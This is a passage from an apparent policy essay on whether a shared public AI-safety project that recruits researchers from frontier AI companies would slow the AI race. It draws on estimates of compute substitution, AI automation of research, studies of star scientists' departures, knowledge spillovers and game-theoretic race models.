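A firm could make up this 4 per cent loss with about 7 per cent more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A firm whose compute grew at that rate would gain the extra 7 per cent in about three weeks.

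The weight of 0.4 is only illustrative, and it matters less than which researchers leave, but there are ways to check it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a firm trying to keep its costs down will spend more on the inputs that contribute most, so each input's share of spending can serve as its weight. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. For research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development.

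| Assumption | Fall in output when a tenth of researchers leave |
|---|---|
| All researchers are equal, with a weight of 0.4 | 4% |
| All are equal, with a weight of one-third | 3.5% |
| All are equal, with a weight of 0.7 | 7% |
| Weight of 0.4, and the leavers are each worth ten of the others | 26% |
| Weight of 0.4, and these stars stay while a tenth of the staff leave | 2% |
| Weight of 0.4, and AI systems already do half the researchers' work | 2% |

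The formula also assumes that a firm can always make up for having fewer people by using more compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If firms can easily substitute compute for people, they should have responded by using far more compute per employee.

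In the simpler model, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.6 per cent rise in compute per employee, which suggests that compute can easily replace researchers. The other model accounts for experiments becoming more expensive as frontier AI models get larger. Its estimate was about zero, which means that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

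If the second result is right, a firm that lost a tenth of its researchers could lose between zero and 10 per cent of its output. It would lose nothing if it had more good ideas than chips to test them on, and the full 10 per cent if its chips were idle for lack of ideas, in which case buying more chips would not help.

The data are too poor to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than the final training of its products. They suggest that companies randomly vary how many people and how much compute each team gets, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers. A public laboratory would learn more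 from the results about how replaceable researchers are than from any existing study.

### Work that AI systems already do

AI has given the leading firms another way to replace people. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025, and that Claude was writing most of it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

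Many of the published figures measure activity, not discoveries. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025 (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, *The Shift to Agentic AI*). OpenAI's research division also runs AI agents for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day a person works, but this counts running time and does not mean that research goes three times faster (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*).

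In OpenAI's more informative November results, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026). But they failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks that involved inference, or running a trained model. They can evidently take over part of a departing engineer's work, but not yet all of it.

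The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating, with no additional people or chips, if each point gained on the index raised research productivity by 15 per cent. A firm above that level could lose quite a few researchers and still speed up. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude's score rose by 16 points over roughly the same period. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the staff's estimate very likely too high.

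The 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably grown. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months.

Automation does not make everyone easier to replace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of complementary tasks, in which plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. As AI improves, people are needed for a smaller share of the tasks, but the firm still needs those tasks done. At Anthropic, people's capacity to review code had become the limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If five people have to check everything that a hundred agents write, losing one of them could reduce the firm's output by a fifth.

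OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. If Hanneke mainly writes code, her firm could probably replace her with AI agents before long. But if she is one of the few people who can tell which experiments are worth a month of compute, losing her would hurt the firm.

A shared project meant to slow the race by hiring such people may not have long to do it. EFAI is due to open less than a year before OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

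### When a star scientist goes

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) offers some evidence from universities of what a group loses with its best people. It covers 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Because the deaths were unexpected, the co-authors were probably not already in decline. The effect was strongest among people working on similar ideas, wherever they were based, which suggests that the scientists' ideas had mattered more to them than practical help in the laboratory.

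A field can benefit from losing a star researcher. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that after a star died, collaborators published less in the star's field but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' work was especially likely to become highly cited. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive. An AI company that lost a dominant research chief might likewise try ideas that the chief had blocked.

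In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the loss of scientists with the loss of facilities. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed some of the universities' buildings. Losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing a tenth of its facilities, and only the loss of scientists had a lasting effect. Dismissing star scientists did particular harm because they had attracted other good scientists.

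These findings suggest that the simple formula may understate the damage when a firm loses someone whom others want to work with. But a firm today can try to replace a researcher by offering a million-dollar salary or using an AI agent, which a university that lost a physicist in the 1930s could not do. An engineer who changes jobs also takes her knowledge to her new colleagues, while a scientist who dies can no longer share it.

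### What movers take with them

A researcher who leaves a firm still remembers which experiments failed, even if a confidentiality agreement forbids her to copy files. If that knowledge helps her new colleagues avoid a few months of dead ends, they catch up with her old firm.

Rough arithmetic shows how large this effect could be. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Suppose one firm's methods are four months ahead of another's. Learning all of them at once would be like giving the second firm 44 per cent more compute. An engineer who moved from the first firm to the second would know only some of these methods, but even a tenth of the lead would be worth nearly 4 per cent more compute. If her old firm had 1,000 equally good researchers, losing her would cut its output by only 0.04 per cent.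 Her knowledge could therefore speed up the rival far more than her absence slowed her old firm.

This danger is greatest when a researcher moves directly to a competitor, as with the staff who brought foreign experience to DeepSeek. A shared project can have the same effect more slowly, as engineers return from secondment and the project publishes its results.

The largest companies might gain most from those results, because they have the most chips and because better methods may help large training runs more. Cunningham and colleagues describe research in which better methods raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A public institute with a modest computer could discover a method that helped Google much more than it helped the institute.

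In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent when the leader's margin narrows from 0.2 to 0.1, whether because rivals gain knowledge or because the leader loses researchers. If the researchers who leave also strengthen the second team, both effects narrow the margin. Closing the gap might still calm governments that fear domination by a rival, but the model does not include this effect.

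A project can limit the spread of companies' secrets through its choice of work. Someone who spends two years developing tests for deception will talk with her colleagues more about those tests than about her old firm's training methods. The project could also recruit mainly from companies behind the leader, or hire doctoral students before they learn any company's secrets. Either policy would keep out some of the most experienced people.

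### Changing the race from outside the firms

For these reasons, some supporters may conclude that a shared project would do more through the research it produces and the norms it spreads than by taking staff from companies. Simple arithmetic supports this view. If 100 of the world's 3,000 frontier researchers left their firms, and all were equally good, the firms' output would fall by little more than 1 per cent. But 100 people would roughly double the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. They would need time to learn the work, and some might come from the companies' own safety teams, but the institute's gain would still be large compared with the firms' loss.

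More safety research could also make restraint more profitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a speed *g* between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

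Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety knowledge, and each firm's profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if they raced together. If *g* is 0.5, their profits would grow by 10 per cent a year, with no risk of disaster, if they kept pace with safety knowledge instead. They would then prefer pacing together to racing together if racing carried an effective risk of disaster above 10 per cent a year. If additional researchers raised *g* to 0.75, profits would grow by 15 per cent a year under pacing, and the firms would prefer it at any risk above 5 per cent.

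That does not guarantee they would pace themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that a firm would not race just because the other did. In between, both racing and pacing are possible, as in the stag hunt, and the firms may race because each expects the other to. Faster safety progress makes pacing possible in more cases. But in the version of the model where risk rises steadily with the distance from safety, both firms still race in some cases, however fast safety advances.

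Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety research as given, so they do not show that a shared project could raise it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very capable AI systems may themselves contribute to safety research. A project that slowed the companies could therefore delay those systems and some of the safety work they would do.

Public knowledge about the companies' models might help too, although the work of Armstrong and colleagues suggests the opposite. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch and respond to one another. If a firm can hide its progress until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to break a tacit agreement to slow down. Companies make new decisions with every AI model, so this account seems closer to the real race than one in which they choose a safety level only once. The risk of hidden progress is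 a good argument for a public institute that measures what companies have built but not yet released.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing tests of its abilities are often badly wrong. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Better public measurements might keep one of them from speeding up to close a gap that doesn't exist, though they could also reveal a real one.

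There is less evidence on norms. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. In the worked case, halving enmity has a larger effect than any of the staff moves. But nobody has measured enmity between AI companies or shown that working together reduces it. The best support is indirect. Russian scientists with Western grants were less willing to work for rogue states, and Amodei reports that companies take more interest in a safety practice after losing a recruit over it. If he is right, Hanneke could influence her firm by telling it why she was leaving, even if it replaced her within a week.

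Drawing researchers into a shared project would not necessarily make AI arrive later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace themselves move as fast as safety knowledge allows, so a project that produced more of that knowledge would let them move faster at the same risk.
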